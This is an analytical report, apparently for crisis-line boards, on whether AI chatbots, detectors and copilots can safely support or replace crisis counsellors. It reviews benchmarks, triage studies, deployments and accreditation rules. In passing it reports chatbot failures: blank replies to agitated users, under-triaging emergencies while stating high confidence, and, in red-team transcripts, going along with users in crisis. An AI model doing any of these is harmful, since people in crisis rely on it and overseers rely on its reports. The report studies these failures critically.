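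Some models sent blank replies. Claude Fable 5, an Anthropic model, did so at the end of 7.5% of conversations, apparently because a filter had blocked its reply. The final reply was blank in 34.2% of conversations in which the user became increasingly agitated, but in only 0.8% of those about planning a suicide. The researchers could not tell whether the filter belonged to Anthropic or to the gateway that connected them to the model. A crisis line would have the same difficulty tracing blank replies if its chatbot depended on several companies' software, and the person seeking help would get no answer.

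### Testing triage with written cases

In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots*, Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues (2026) tested whether chatbots could judge how soon somebody needed to be seen. They created 112 short cases, 28 at each of four levels: routine care, assessment within a week, assessment within 24 to 48 hours, and immediate assessment. A language model wrote the cases and a psychiatrist checked every one. Each chatbot received all the relevant facts of a case in a single message and chose a level.

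The chatbots recognised most emergencies, but in 23 of 415 emergency trials (5.5%) they chose a less urgent level, always 24 to 48 hours. This rate is uncertain (95% confidence interval 1.8% to 15.9%), in part because all the trials reuse the same 28 emergency cases. In these 23 trials, the chatbot had often noticed a severe deterioration but reasoned that the person was not actively suicidal or violent.

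Of the chatbots' 786 wrong answers, 763 were too urgent. For people who needed to be seen within a week, the chatbots chose correctly only 19.6% of the time, below the 25% expected from guessing. A triage line with this tendency would rarely turn away someone in danger but would fill its urgent appointments with people who could have waited.

The answer key is least reliable for the same middle cases. The researchers asked 50 clinicians to rate the cases. Two clinicians rating the same case agreed only 63% of the time, and they disagreed more often on middle cases than on extreme ones. Some of the chatbots' errors on the middle cases are probably disagreements that two psychiatrists might also have had. The chatbots missed 8.1% of the emergencies on which at least three-quarters of the clinicians agreed, somewhat more than they missed among all emergencies.

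Suppliers sometimes propose that a chatbot should pass a person to a counsellor whenever it is unsure. This rule would have caught none of the 23 emergencies that the chatbots in this test missed, because they rated their confidence as high in all 23 cases. They gave the same rating in 95.6% of answers overall.

Two of the researchers work for Microsoft, which sells a health chatbot, and Microsoft paid for the clinicians' ratings. The test covered 15 models from eight companies, and the results were unflattering for all of them, so I doubt Microsoft's involvement affected the findings much.

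### Recognising a crisis and answering it

In *Between Help and Harm* (2026), Arnaiz-Rodriguez, Baidal and colleagues took 2,046 test messages from 12 public collections of mental health text, sorted them into categories such as suicidal ideation and self-harm, and sent each one three times to each of five models. After comparing a language model's scores with those of human experts, they used it to score the replies from 1 (harmful) to 5 (fully appropriate).

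GPT-5-nano and DeepSeek v3.2 gave very few harmful replies, while GPT-4o-mini, Llama 4 Scout and Grok 4 Fast gave considerably more. All five responded poorly to indirect hints of danger and resorted to formulaic replies. These are small or older models, and a current one would probably do better.

GPT-4o-mini agreed best with the experts on which messages signalled a crisis, so the researchers used it to label the whole test set. Yet it was among the models that gave the most unsafe replies. The same pattern of good recognition and weaker action appears in DistressBench. A detection rate quoted by a supplier therefore does not measure how safely the chatbot replies.

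### What a single reply leaves out

A crisis counsellor has to draw information out of people who may be ashamed, drunk or unwilling to answer. In the triage test, the median message was 564 words long and contained every fact needed for the right answer. Few people in crisis write messages that long and complete. Weilnhammer and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test whether a chatbot notices missing information and asks for it.

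DistressBench includes longer conversations, and models scored lower on them than on single messages (68.5% against 74.2%). But the user's messages are fixed in advance, so the user never gets angry, lies or stops answering because of what the chatbot wrote. The score also depends only on the last reply, so a model loses points if it gave the hotline number earlier and did not repeat it.

Chatbots seem to respond worse in very long conversations, although the evidence is thin. Rein and colleagues include 20 transcripts of about 40 exchanges each, in which testers deliberately tried to make one model respond badly. They recorded a violation in 18, most often that the chatbot went along with a user in crisis. Ordinary callers are not trying to break the software, but someone who is very unwell may push a conversation in the same direction without meaning to.

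A deeper weakness of the answer keys is that a chatbot could gain ten points on the benchmark by meeting more criteria, yet clinicians might not consider it a better helper. The clinicians who checked the marking also recorded whether they would send each final reply to a real person. The replies they would send had met 66.5% of the criteria on average, and those they would not send had met 58.2%. The gap was small, and the clinicians hardly agreed with one another about which replies were fit to send.

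### Missed cases and false alarms in 10,000 contacts

Many proposals rely on a risk detector, software that reads a conversation and raises an alert if the person seems to be in danger. Its sensitivity is the share of high-risk people it flags. Its specificity is the share of everyone else that it correctly leaves alone. A board can turn these percentages into people with two formulas:

Missed cases = contacts × share at high risk × (1 − sensitivity)

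False alarms = contacts × (1 − share at high risk) × (1 − specificity)

Suppose a line receives 10,000 contacts and 2% of them, or 200 people, are at high risk. Counsellors at Hong Kong's Open Up rated about 1% of the people they screened as high risk, and a line for suicidal people would see a higher share. A detector with 95% sensitivity and 95% specificity would miss 10 of the 200. It would also flag 5% of the other 9,800 people, which is 490 false alarms. Only 28% of the 680 alerts staff received would be about someone at high risk.

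| Detector | At high risk | Sensitivity | Specificity | Missed | False alarms | Alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic example | 2% | 95% | 95% | 10 | 490 | 28% |
| Same detector, suicide line | 10% | 95% | 95% | 50 | 450 | 68% |
| More cautious setting | 2% | 99% | 80% | 2 | 1,960 | 9% |
| Published test, as measured | 2% | 100% | 99.4% | 0 | 59 | 77% |
| Published test, low end of the range | 2% | 93.8% | 97.7% | 12 | 225 | 45% |

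The second row uses the same software as the first but misses five times as many people, because more of the callers are in danger. A detector that is acceptable on an information helpline could therefore be unacceptable on a suicide line. The more cautious setting in the third row produces 1,960 false alarms, which would take 490 hours to check if a counsellor needed 15 minutes for each. The invented line from the cost calculation, with eight contacts an hour, receives 10,000 contacts in about 52 days. Checking its false alarms at this setting would take more than nine hours of counselling time a day, nearly all the time its chatbot was supposed to save.

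The last two rows come from *Human-in-the-Loop Suicide Risk Detection and Clinical Escalation* (Glasner, Michero and Stewart, 2026), which tested the detector behind a wellbeing chatbot called Sona. The detector flagged all 58 sample dialogues in which experts had identified active suicidal thoughts, and cleared 307 of the 309 in which they had seen no sign of risk. These results are excellent, but with only 58 such dialogues in the test, the detector could still miss about 6% of cases, which is why the table has two rows for the same test. The comparison group also left out ambiguous dialogues, where false alarms are most likely.

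To be reasonably sure that a detector misses fewer than one in 100 high-risk cases, a service needs to test it on about 300 confirmed high-risk conversations and find no misses. If 2% of contacts are at high risk, finding those 300 conversations means reading around 15,000 transcripts.

Counsellors also miss people at risk of suicide, especially when they don't ask about it. A fair comparison with chatbots needs the same two percentages for existing staff, which few crisis lines could supply today.

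### After the alert

The detector was the strongest part of Sona's system. During the second phase of the study, 172 of 650 users triggered at least one alert by reporting suicidal thoughts on a questionnaire or through their messages to the chatbot. A clinician tried to contact them after about 12 minutes on average, first by phone and then by text message or email. Clinicians reached only 73 of the 172 (42.4%).

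In the basic example, the detector finds 190 of the 200 people at high risk and misses 10. At that rate, staff would reach about 81 of the 190 and miss the other 109. A crisis line should do better than this, because it can pass people to a counsellor while they are still in the conversation, whereas Sona's users had joined a wellbeing study and weren't expecting a call. Still, a board that compares detectors but ignores the handover is overlooking the larger risk.

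Sona's detector also analyzed each conversation only after it had ended, which is tolerable in a wellbeing app but far too late on a crisis line. Clinicians were on duty around the clock on weekdays but not at weekends, when 8 of the 50 alerts from conversations came. More than half of the users whom clinicians never reached kept talking to the chatbot.

Only one person was having thoughts of suicide when a clinician assessed them. This person had triggered an alert at the start of the study, but staff could not reach them by phone, email or text, so nobody could act on it until the questionnaire raised another alert a month later. This time the person answered a text message and described a concrete plan. The clinician asked the county crisis service for a welfare check, and police found the person, who denied any intent.

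### Rising scores and what they leave open

Chatbots have improved quickly on the basics. *A Comparison of Responses from Human Therapists and Large Language Model–Based Chatbots* (2025) found that only three of seven chatbots gave a specific phone number to a user who had become suicidal. In a test of 29 chatbot apps, summarised in the 2026 review mentioned above, none responded adequately and 14 fell short of even a relaxed standard. In DistressBench, most models give a crisis line even in the conversations that count against them. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, from 2025, scored 41.2% on that benchmark, and the company's Muse Spark 1.2 scored 88.4% about a year later. Tests from 2024 or 2025 therefore cover products that few suppliers would now sell.

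The improvement is uneven, though. Muse Spark 1.3 scored lower than 1.2. Claude Fable 5.1 beat Fable 5 only because it sent fewer blank replies, and it did slightly worse on the conversations that both answered. In the triage test, the newer version recognised more emergencies than the older one in two model families, fewer in one, and the same number in another. A supplier's upgrade to the latest model is therefore a reason to test the chatbot again.

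A product can also behave differently from the model inside it. Weilnhammer and colleagues contrast their 5.5% with an evaluation of ChatGPT Health, a consumer product, which underestimated the urgency of 51.6% of emergencies. Those cases were medical, not psychiatric, so the figures are not directly comparable, but the gap is large enough to justify testing the actual chatbot, with its own instructions and filters. Rein and colleagues keep half of their conversations unpublished and will score models on them on request, so a board could ask a supplier to submit its model.

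*I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (2026), a study of people with suicidal thoughts and other mental health concerns who use chatbots, notes that no evaluation of general-purpose chatbots has been shown to predict safety or outcomes for high-risk users. Nobody yet knows whether people who talk to a chatbot that scores 88% are safer a week later than people who talk to one that scores 71%.

These tests also reward a chatbot for sending people elsewhere. That is the right standard for a general-purpose assistant, which should recognise danger and give the number of a crisis line. But when a chatbot replaces a line's counsellors, it is what people reach when they call that number. It can't do the counsellors' job by telling callers to ring 988 or by giving them treatment referrals. Such referrals made no detectable difference to the callers Gould and colleagues interviewed. The median model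 scored 46% on the DistressBench skill closest to a counsellor's work, taking practical steps to reduce the person's distress.

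## Choosing which tasks to automate

Software that can't do a counsellor's whole job may still do parts of it well, and most AI on crisis lines does only a part. For each part, a board should find out what work the tool takes from staff, how good the evidence is, and how the service could end up replacing staff without anyone having decided to.

| Use | Work it takes from staff | Who can catch a mistake | Sign of substitution |
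|---|---|---|---|
| Training simulator | Role-play with trainers | The trainer, before the trainee answers anyone | Trainees start on live contacts without having practised with a person |
| Notes and summaries | Writing up contacts | The counsellor who had the conversation | Managers cut shifts by the minutes saved |
| Quality review | Reading transcripts, listening to calls | A supervisor who still checks a sample | Supervisors' posts disappear |
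| Risk flags and queue order | Deciding who needs help first | Often nobody, until the person's turn comes | People rated low risk no longer reach a human |
| Copilot | Wording replies | The counsellor, before sending | Each counsellor has to hold more conversations at once |
| Chatbot for people waiting | Nothing, if the same staff keep answering | The counsellor who takes over | Managers count these people as answered and leave posts empty |
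| Chatbot alone | The whole conversation | Someone who reads the transcript later | Counsellors used to do this work |

### Practising on a simulated caller

New counsellors usually learn by role-play, which takes experienced people away from callers. De Kindertelefoon, the Dutch child helpline, trained more than 340 volunteers in 2023. A program called Lilobot can stand in for the role-play partner by playing a bullied child, who may leave the chat if the trainee skips steps such as building rapport. *Controlled Yet Natural* (Al Owayyed, Denga and Brinkman, 2025) describes a version that uses a language model to interpret what trainees type and to word the child's answers, while fixed rules still govern what the child believes and wants. The 37 people who tried both versions found the new one more believable. The researchers recruited them online, not from a helpline, and did not test whether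 they became better counsellors.

In *Can LLM-Simulated Practice and Feedback Upskill Human Counselors?*, Louie and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 94 novices to practise on a simulated patient with or without automated feedback. The novices who got feedback improved at asking questions and at reflecting back what the patient said. Those who only practised did not improve, and they became less empathetic. A board buying a simulator should therefore ask who or what will give trainees feedback.

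The American company ReflexAI sells simulators and automated feedback to more than 20 centres in the 988 network. Its chief executive, Sam Dorison, says trainees who completed eight or more simulations did 18% better on risk assessments and 16% better at building trust (Hepburn, in *Can AI Train Crisis Counselors?*). ReflexAI's own research brief (2025) links heavy use of simulations to a 16% gain in adherence to clinical standards, and moderate use to a 5% gain. The simulations may have caused these gains, but the same figures could appear if the keenest trainees did the most simulations.

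### Notes and quality review

Counsellors seem to want help with paperwork more than with talking to people. *Designing Trustworthy AI for Helplines for Automated Data Entry*, by Tech Matters, the non-profit behind the helpline software Aselo, describes record-keeping as critical for protecting callers but mentally demanding. Of 20 counsellors interviewed on an Indian crisis line, 10 asked for automatic summaries. At the Dutch line 113, counsellors often opened a reply-suggestion tool just after receiving a chat from triage. *Real-time assistance in suicide prevention helplines using a deep learning-based recommender system*, by Salmi, Mérelle and colleagues, interprets this as a possible sign that they wanted a summary.

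A counsellor who has just finished a conversation can easily correct the software's notes, but one who reads a summary at handover wasn't there and can't tell from it whether the software has left out a mention of suicide. Handover summaries therefore need a link to the full text, and counsellors need time to read it.

Automated quality review looks attractive because supervisors can read only a fraction of conversations. ReflexAI's software analyses all of them and could direct supervisors to the ones that went badly. But a service that scores every conversation also builds a collection of its counsellors' best work, which a developer needs to train a chatbot to replace them.

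### Risk flags on Arabic calls

In *Assessing Suicide Risk in Arabic Crisis Helpline Calls*, Ma, El Hachem and colleagues (2026) tested risk flags outside English, using calls to Lebanon's national suicide line. The line's operators record each caller's suicidal thoughts on a standard scale. The researchers trained language models to predict from a transcript whether the operator had recorded a method, an intent or a plan, which they counted as high risk. Software at the helpline transcribed the calls and removed names, so the recordings never left the service. Few lines could promise callers the same privacy if they sent audio to a supplier.

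The researchers held back 60 calls for testing, 18 of them high risk. Their main Arabic model found 12 of the 18 and raised three false alarms. Their main model using English translations found 16 and raised six. With so few calls, the difference could easily be due to chance. At the English model's rates, a line where 300 of every 1,000 calls were high risk, as in this sample, would miss about 33 of them and get 100 false alarms. Before it was trained on the line's own calls, the Arabic model found none of the 18, so a board should be wary of a detector that has not been trained on its callers' language.

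The labels come from the operators, so at best the software repeats their judgement, including their mistakes. Because it reads the whole call, it can help choose calls for supervisor review or follow-up, as the researchers propose, but it can't decide whom to answer first. Ordering a queue requires information collected before the conversation, such as a first message or a questionnaire, and some users of Hong Kong's Open Up learned to exaggerate on the questionnaire. Queue ordering starts to replace staff when the service uses the ranking to decide who gets a human at all, rather than who goes first.

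### The copilot on an Indian crisis line

*Benefits and Barriers to Human-AI Teaming for Crisis Counseling* (Pham, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2026) is the fullest account yet of a copilot in use on a crisis line. It covers a free, 24-hour WhatsApp service run by India's Vandrevala Foundation, which gave the copilot to all of the line's more than 200 counsellors in March 2025. The tool has since supported over 200,000 conversations. When a counsellor requests a draft, it appears in a separate panel, and the counsellor sends, edits or discards it. The researchers interviewed 20 counsellors, watched eight at work, surveyed 56 and compared the copilot's drafts with the messages that counsellors sent.

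All but one of the 56 counsellors rated the tool helpful, 84% said it helped them structure sentences, and 79% said it reduced their stress. Some interviewees valued it as a second pair of eyes. One said it had picked up the absence of a client's husband, which changed the counsellor's whole view of the case. Another said that when rushed they tended to "forget the empathy part", and the drafts reminded them.

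These ratings make the tool look somewhat better than it is, because the survey went only to the 69 counsellors who had used it for at least a month. People who tried it and gave up were represented mainly in the interviews.

The messages counsellors sent are more informative. Pham and colleagues collected 94,209 messages that 108 counsellors had sent while using the copilot. They set aside about 70%, mostly because the counsellor had changed almost nothing, and analysed the other 27,778. Counsellors had removed a question from more than half of these. They had removed an expression of empathy from a third and added one to only 7%. Counsellors praised the copilot for its empathy, but their edits suggest that its drafts often contained too much.

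The removed questions are harder to judge. Some counsellors cut early questions so that the client could set the pace, and interviewees complained that the copilot moved to coping techniques "way too soon". Cutting a premature question is good practice. But counsellors have to ask about suicide, and the researchers did not separate those questions from the rest, so we can't tell from the figures whether counsellors ever deleted one.

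Of the 20 counsellors interviewed, 13 said they usually or always edited the drafts, but most of the messages went out nearly unchanged. A few heavy users may account for many of the unedited messages, since some interviewees had requested fewer than 100 drafts and others more than 10,000. Counsellors may also edit less than they think. Either way, for a large share of messages, counsellors now approve a reply instead of writing one.

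More than half of the interviewees worried about losing skills. One feared being unprepared for phone calls, where the copilot offers no drafts. Yet 70% of those surveyed said the copilot had improved their skills. Both groups could be right, because a new volunteer may learn good phrases from the drafts and still not learn to manage without them. The researchers did not test how well anyone worked without the copilot.

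New counsellors were also the least convinced that the copilot helped keep clients safe. Only 45% of those with under six months' experience agreed, compared with at least 75% of each longer-serving group. The groups are small (7 to 20 people), but the pattern is a concern for a manager who hopes a copilot will make up for shorter training. One new counsellor preferred to write alone in high-risk cases because waiting for a draft took too long.

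Nobody measured what happened to the clients. Pham and colleagues cite earlier work on the same line in which the copilot improved counselling on 23 quality measures, but they acknowledge that counsellors' approval is not evidence of better care. One of the lead researchers owns shares in two mental health companies.

The 70% figure does not prove that counsellors add little, because it covers only the messages for which they chose to request a draft, and nobody knows in advance which drafts will need changing. Substitution is more likely to happen gradually. Four-fifths of those surveyed said the copilot made them more efficient, and the benefits they listed included handling more chats at once. If managers require each counsellor to handle more chats, the line can leave vacancies unfilled, but counsellors will have less time to read the drafts they approve.

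Pham and colleagues suggest relieving that pressure by letting willing clients talk to an autonomous chatbot, with escalation when needed, so that everyone else gets a human who no longer has to hurry. They call the feasibility of this arrangement an open question. The change would also turn a copilot project into partial replacement of staff, unless the service kept the same number of counsellors.

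### Other tests of copilots

Salmi and colleagues ran a randomized trial of a tool that helps counsellors at 113 reply to help-seekers. The tool searches past chats that help-seekers rated well, finds the situations most like the current one, and shows the counsellor five replies from them instead of writing its own. It also blocks copying and pasting, so counsellors have to put the suggestion in their own words, which keeps them thinking.

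The 27 counsellors with the tool rated their ability to handle difficult situations at 7.5 out of 10, and the 21 without it at 7.9, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The researchers had wanted 74 participants, so they could have missed a modest effect. Replies came about three seconds faster with the tool, but this could also be due to chance, so it does not confirm the Indian counsellors' belief that a copilot made them faster.

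Counsellors often used the tool at the wrong moment, such as after they had already replied. When they used it properly, its suggestions were useful 83% of the time. Empower Work, the American text line for workers, had a similar experience. Its counsellors used their AI assistant less than expected, and surveys found that many had forgotten it was there or did not know how to use it during a shift, according to Stanford Social Innovation Review. The charity began introducing the tool in the middle of training instead of at the end. Low use is therefore weak evidence that staff are hostile, and it gives even less reason to try a chatbot without staff.

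Sahar, a chat line in Israel that answers in Hebrew and Arabic, has gone further in training a model on its own chats. Astrin, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, took 1,000 chats in each language that the counsellors themselves had rated as effective. They trained a freely available model on 800 and tested it on the other 200. Its suggested replies were closer in meaning and strategy to what the counsellors had written than those of models without this training. The training needed only one graphics card, so a small service could keep its transcripts in-house.

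A suggested reply's similarity to a counsellor's does not show that it would help, and the ratings reflect how the counsellor thought the chat had gone. No counsellor used the suggestions in a live conversation during this test. Astrin and colleagues state that the system isn't meant to replace human judgement, but its instructions describe the model as an assistant that supports people seeking help, as if it were talking to them directly. A copilot that drafts every reply could become a chatbot with little change, so the safeguard has to be a rule about who sends messages.

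### Koko's experiment

The best-known dispute over AI-written support involved Koko, a peer-support platform. In January 2023 its co-founder, Rob Morris, announced on Twitter that Koko had used GPT-3 in some 30,000 messages to help about 4,000 people. Volunteers could ask for a draft, then send it or change it. According to Morris, recipients rated messages written with AI significantly higher than those people wrote alone, and response times halved. Koko still withdrew the feature within days. Morris wrote that it didn't work once people learned a machine had helped, because "simulated empathy feels weird, empty".

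Critics objected that Koko had experimented on people in distress without their informed consent or an ethics board's review. Morris replied that no one had unknowingly chatted with GPT-3, that volunteers had chosen whether to use the drafts, and that the test was exempt from the usual consent rules.

I think the critics had the better argument. Telling someone that a bot helped write a message doesn't tell them that a company is comparing their reaction with other people's. A person who has just asked for help is also in a poor position to refuse. Koko could have asked users when they joined, before they needed support.

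The result is weak evidence because Koko announced it in a series of tweets, without the details needed to check it. Volunteers also decided when to use AI, so the messages written with and without it may have answered different kinds of problems. Still, the reported pattern of people liking messages until they learn AI helped write them is plausible, and it matters for any line that uses a copilot.

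### When callers ask whether they are talking to AI

People contacting the Indian line were already asking whether they were talking to an AI before it had a copilot. In *Are you an AI?*, Shah, Swaminathan and colleagues (2026) used a language model to search 75,777 of the line's chats, all handled by counsellors without AI assistance. Clients suspected AI in 1,157 of them, or 1.5%, and the monthly share rose from 0.8% in June 2024 to 2.6% in March 2025. Clients often became suspicious after repetitive replies or unanswered questions. Some may also have been reacting to the automated messages that open many chats.

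Most counsellors responded with reassurance, such as "I assure you; this is not ai!", and most clients then dropped the subject. When counsellors steered the conversation elsewhere instead, about half of the clients pressed the point, became frustrated or left.

A counsellor using a copilot can't honestly give the same reassurance. They could accurately say, "I'm a person, and I sometimes use software to help me word things", but nobody has tested how people in crisis respond to that. In the later study, 14 of the 20 interviewees had cut down their use of the copilot after clients questioned whether they were human. A service should agree on an honest answer before it introduces the tool, so that counsellors don't have to improvise or lie.

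### A chatbot for people in the queue

Nobody appears to have published results from a chatbot that talks to people while they wait for a crisis line. The closest evidence is the opinion of crisis-line workers. *Crisis-line workers’ perspectives on AI in suicide prevention* reports interviews with 13 volunteers and staff at Shout in May 2024. One volunteer imagined somebody at risk giving up in a four-hour queue, and thought an AI would "probably" be safer than nobody.

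They also thought some texters might prefer software. Texters often apologise for taking up a volunteer's time, and survivors of abuse may find it easier to confide in something that can't judge them. Others fear that the service will call the police. One volunteer guessed that about three-quarters of high-risk texters stop replying once asked for their surname or address.

That last advantage conflicts with safety. A chatbot that reassured people because it would never call for help could not act when someone was dying. Letting it call for help would frighten the same people away. The service would have to tell texters at the start whether the chatbot could call for help.

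Another volunteer worried that a texter who got a bot while others got a person would feel unworthy of a human's help. Offering the chatbot as a choice, and keeping the texter's place in the queue while they use it, would avoid some of this harm and make it harder for managers to treat the chatbot as the whole service.

### Stated reluctance and actual use

In the Australian survey that Neville cites, about half of people said automation would make them less likely to contact Lifeline. In 2019 and 2020, Ma, O’Riordan and colleagues questioned 1,300 members of the public and 553 people who had used Lifeline (*Consumer Perspectives on the Use of Artificial Intelligence Technology and Automation*, 2022). The two groups gave similar answers. About a fifth supported using technology to collect information about callers, and a third opposed it.

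The question was about software that would help counsellors, for example by measuring a caller's distress, and it began by stating that a real person always answers. Even so, about 70% of the reluctant respondents who gave a reason said they wanted to talk to a real person, and many assumed that a machine would take over. A crisis line that introduces only a note-taking tool may therefore lose callers unless it tells them clearly that a human will still answer.

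Use of AI since then suggests the opposite. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users showed explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, which is about 1.2 million people a week. The 988 line gets roughly 160,000 contacts a week at its busiest. The figures aren't directly comparable, because OpenAI's covers people worldwide and 988's covers contacts in the United States, but evidently a great many people in crisis do talk to chatbots.

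Ajmani, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Seeking Late Night Life Lines*, asked 53 Americans why they had turned to AI in a crisis. About a third had no access to a professional or a friend at that moment, and a third feared judgement. Others did not want to burden anyone. Most (79%) were satisfied with the conversation, and more than half had never tried a helpline. The researchers recruited participants through a mental health charity's website and newsletter, so people who tried AI and came to harm may be missing. Only four of the 53 described active suicidal thoughts. Several of the researchers work at Microsoft, which makes one of the chatbots in question. The researchers cautiously conclude that a chatbot should help people towards human contact.

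The Indian chats have the opposite bias, because the clients had chosen to contact a human service. Among those who suspected AI and stated a clear preference, 250 wanted a human and two wanted AI. Most of those who raised the subject expressed no preference.

People may confide in ChatGPT and still feel cheated when they find that a crisis line has given them a chatbot. Those who prefer software can already get it on their phones, so a line that replaces its counsellors adds little for them and takes away the people its other callers wanted to talk to. The stronger reason for a line to run its own chatbot is that it could pass people to a counsellor, which means keeping some counsellors.

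None of these studies gave people in crisis a real choice between waiting for a person and talking to a chatbot immediately. A crisis line could offer that choice, with the expected wait shown and both options clearly labelled, and record what people chose and whether they changed their minds. It should repeat the test at quiet and busy times. If many people pick the chatbot when the wait is 40 minutes but few do when it is two minutes, those who picked it during the long wait mostly wanted a quick answer, which more counsellors could have given them.

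## Checking accreditation standards and the law

A plan to replace counsellors with a chatbot may be subject to accreditation standards and to laws. The standards fit a crisis line's work closely, but they bind only services that agree to meet them, usually because a network or funder expects it. Most of the laws bind health plans, licensed clinicians or companies offering therapy. A charity that runs a free helpline with unlicensed volunteers can therefore fall outside both.

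### When a crisis line needs accreditation

In the United States, a charity can generally open a helpline without accreditation, a certificate from an outside body that a service meets that body's published standards. The main exception is the 988 network. The 988 Lifeline's *988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline Minimum Standards for Crisis Contact Centers* (2025) requires centres to be accredited. An unaccredited centre can join only if its area clearly needs one, and must then get accredited within a year. The network accepts certificates from seven organisations, including the American Association of Suicidology (AAS), the International Council for Helplines (ICH) and the Joint Commission, as well as some state and county licences.

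Some states have their own accreditation rules. The Mississippi Department of Mental Health's *Rule 19.11 Certification Standards for 988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline Centers* requires the state's centres to be accredited, take part in the national network's agreement, and offer phone, text and chat support around the clock.

Accreditation costs little compared with running a crisis line. The American Association of Suicidology (AAS) charges $4,750 for a first accreditation and $3,700 for a renewal, plus $750 for each additional service, according to its *Accreditation Informational Packet* (2025). Accreditation lasts three years. A service must have operated for at least six months before it applies, so even if AAS were willing to accredit a chatbot, people in crisis would have to use it before it was accredited.

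### The 988 network's rules

The network's minimum standards don't mention AI, but several would stop a centre from letting a chatbot answer. A centre may not manage incoming calls with an answering service or an "automated attendant", forward them to a third party, or let untrained staff answer or triage contacts. A voice chatbot that picked up 988 calls would almost certainly count as an automated attendant. If it ran on a supplier's system, the centre might also be forwarding calls to a third party.

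The rules on texts and chats are less clear, because the list of banned practices mostly covers phone calls. But centres must handle written conversations through the network's own platform or an agreed state one, so a centre couldn't simply connect a chatbot of its choice.

Under another rule, busy centres may not adopt measures that compromise clinical standards, delay immediate support or "triage based on risk". They also may not divert contacts or multitask in ways that disrupt a conversation. Giving low-risk contacts to a chatbot while counsellors take the rest looks like triage by risk. A manager who used a copilot as a reason to make each counsellor hold more chats could also breach the rule.

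SAMHSA's *FY 2026 Cooperative Agreement for 988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline Administrator*, which sets the federal government's terms for the organisation that runs the network, requires a priority queue for people who report suicidal thoughts in the survey before a chat or text. This rule and the previous one can probably both stand despite the apparent contradiction, because the network is ordering a shared queue in which everyone is waiting for a human, while a centre that sorted its own contacts might be deciding who gets one.

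The same terms include the strictest rule on AI in this field: "All artificial intelligence use must be approved by SAMHSA." They encourage AI for one purpose, reviewing the quality of more conversations. Vibrant won the $255 million award in May 2026, according to SAMHSA (2026). The approval rule is listed among the administrator's own duties, so it covers software that Vibrant runs, but it is less clear whether it covers a tool that a local centre buys with state money. A centre should get a written answer from Vibrant before it signs a contract.

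Federal guidance adds little. The *National Guidelines for a Behavioral Health Coordinated System of Crisis Care* (2025) include about a page on AI, and they are recommendations, not conditions of membership.

### What AAS requires

The American Association of Suicidology (AAS), a membership organisation for suicide prevention, has accredited crisis services since 1976. Its most detailed public document, *Accreditation standards* (2024), summarises the minimum requirements in the 14th edition of its standards. The table compares these with the 988 network's rules, including those in its *988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline Suicide Safety Policy* (2024), and gives my view of whether a chatbot with no staff behind it could comply.

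| Area | AAS minimum | 988 network | Could a chatbot alone comply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staffing | Trained crisis specialists answer at all hours, or another accredited centre covers the gaps | Trained staff or volunteers answer; cover at all hours is preferred | No |
| Training | 40 hours before working alone, including eight alongside a colleague and at least five observed crisis situations | Everyone who answers must pass the network's courses | No; the rules are about people |
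| Supervision | A supervisor within reach at all hours; a formal review of each worker at least once a year | A supervisor available whenever the centre is open | Only in part; staff could review transcripts |
| Risk assessment | Ask everyone directly about suicide, then cover desire, capability, intent and buffers | The same four subjects, after a positive answer | In form, yes; a script can ask the questions |
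| Emergencies | Written procedures; specialists can get help without ending the call | Least invasive option first; check that responders arrived | No |
| Follow-up | Documented calls where there is a risk of suicide | Two conversations offered, with the first contact within 24 to 72 hours | No |

AAS requires a service to meet every minimum on suicide assessment, emergencies and calls from worried third parties before it can qualify, so a good record in one of these areas can't make up for a failure in another.

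The emergency rules are the hardest for a chatbot to meet because they depend on working with outside services. A 988 centre must have a formal arrangement with its nearest 911 centre, and with the local mobile crisis team if there is one. If the centre can't confirm that responders reached the person, staff must document what they did to find out. The policy containing these rules was due for review in May 2026, so centres should check that they have the current version.

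The 14th edition also requires crisis programmes to make somebody responsible for evaluating the "effectiveness and model drift" of their software if it uses any kind of AI to support people in crisis. Drift is a change over time in how well a model performs. The requirement covers both rented and owned software, and most small services will rent.

The requirement is modest, as the summary doesn't specify how often the person must check, what test to use or what result should make the service switch the tool off. I read the requirement as allowing tools that assist counsellors, since other clauses still require crisis specialists to answer and give "continuous emotional support".

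A 15th edition has since replaced the 14th. The American Association of Suicidology's (AAS) *15th Edition Summary of Significant Changes* doesn't mention AI, so a service would need to ask AAS whether the clause remains in the full manual. Under the new edition, AAS accredits chat and text as services in their own right. Crisis Text Line had already become the first accredited text-based service, according to AAS's *Crisis Text Line Becomes the First Text-Based Service to Receive Accreditation*. A service can therefore be accredited without telephones, but it still needs people to staff it.

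Two other changes may help a service that can't recruit. Certified peer support professionals, who draw on their own experience of mental illness or recovery, now qualify as crisis specialists. "Warmlines", which offer general emotional support, don't have to meet every 988 standard, though their staff still need training in responding to suicidal callers.

### Other accrediting bodies

ICH, formerly Contact USA, has accredited helplines for more than 50 years. Its programmes cover crisis lines, chat and text services, domestic violence lines and peer support, according to LifeLine International's *United States of America (ICH)*. The older manual's headings, listed in the Maryland Department of Health's *Best Practices Documents*, include training and the "supervision and evaluation of crisis line specialists". The current standards have sections on training and programme management, according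 to ReflexAI (2025), which promotes its simulator and quality-review software as ways to meet them. A line without counsellors would have nobody to train or evaluate under these headings. An ICH-accredited line should read the full manual for the exact rules on risk assessment, emergencies and software.

CARF International, which accredits health and social services, says in *CARF implements first AI standard in health and human services accreditation* that it was the first accreditor to adopt an AI standard. Under the standard, an organisation that uses AI to deliver a service must have written policies and procedures for it. This requirement is useful, but a service could meet it and still have a poor chatbot. The 988 network accepts CARF's certificate only if it includes suicide assessment.

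The main UK certificate is the voluntary Helplines Standard, which Helplines Partnership's *Helplines Standard* describes as defining and certifying best practice in helpline work. The safeguarding charity Thirtyone:eight, which is certified for 2023 to 2026, describes the standard as independently audited and as covering recruitment, training, supervision and the treatment of service users (*Helplines Standard 2023-26*). According to Helplines Partnership, version six adds a section that separates the helpline from the wider organisation, and criteria on the wellbeing of managers and supervisors. Much of this concerns the people who run and answer a helpline. A UK charity that replaced all of them would have little to show an auditor, but it could give up the certificate and continue operating.

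Helplines for children have newer guidance. Child Helpline International (2026), a federation of these helplines, published AI guidelines for its members in July. The guidelines are advisory and do not provide certification.

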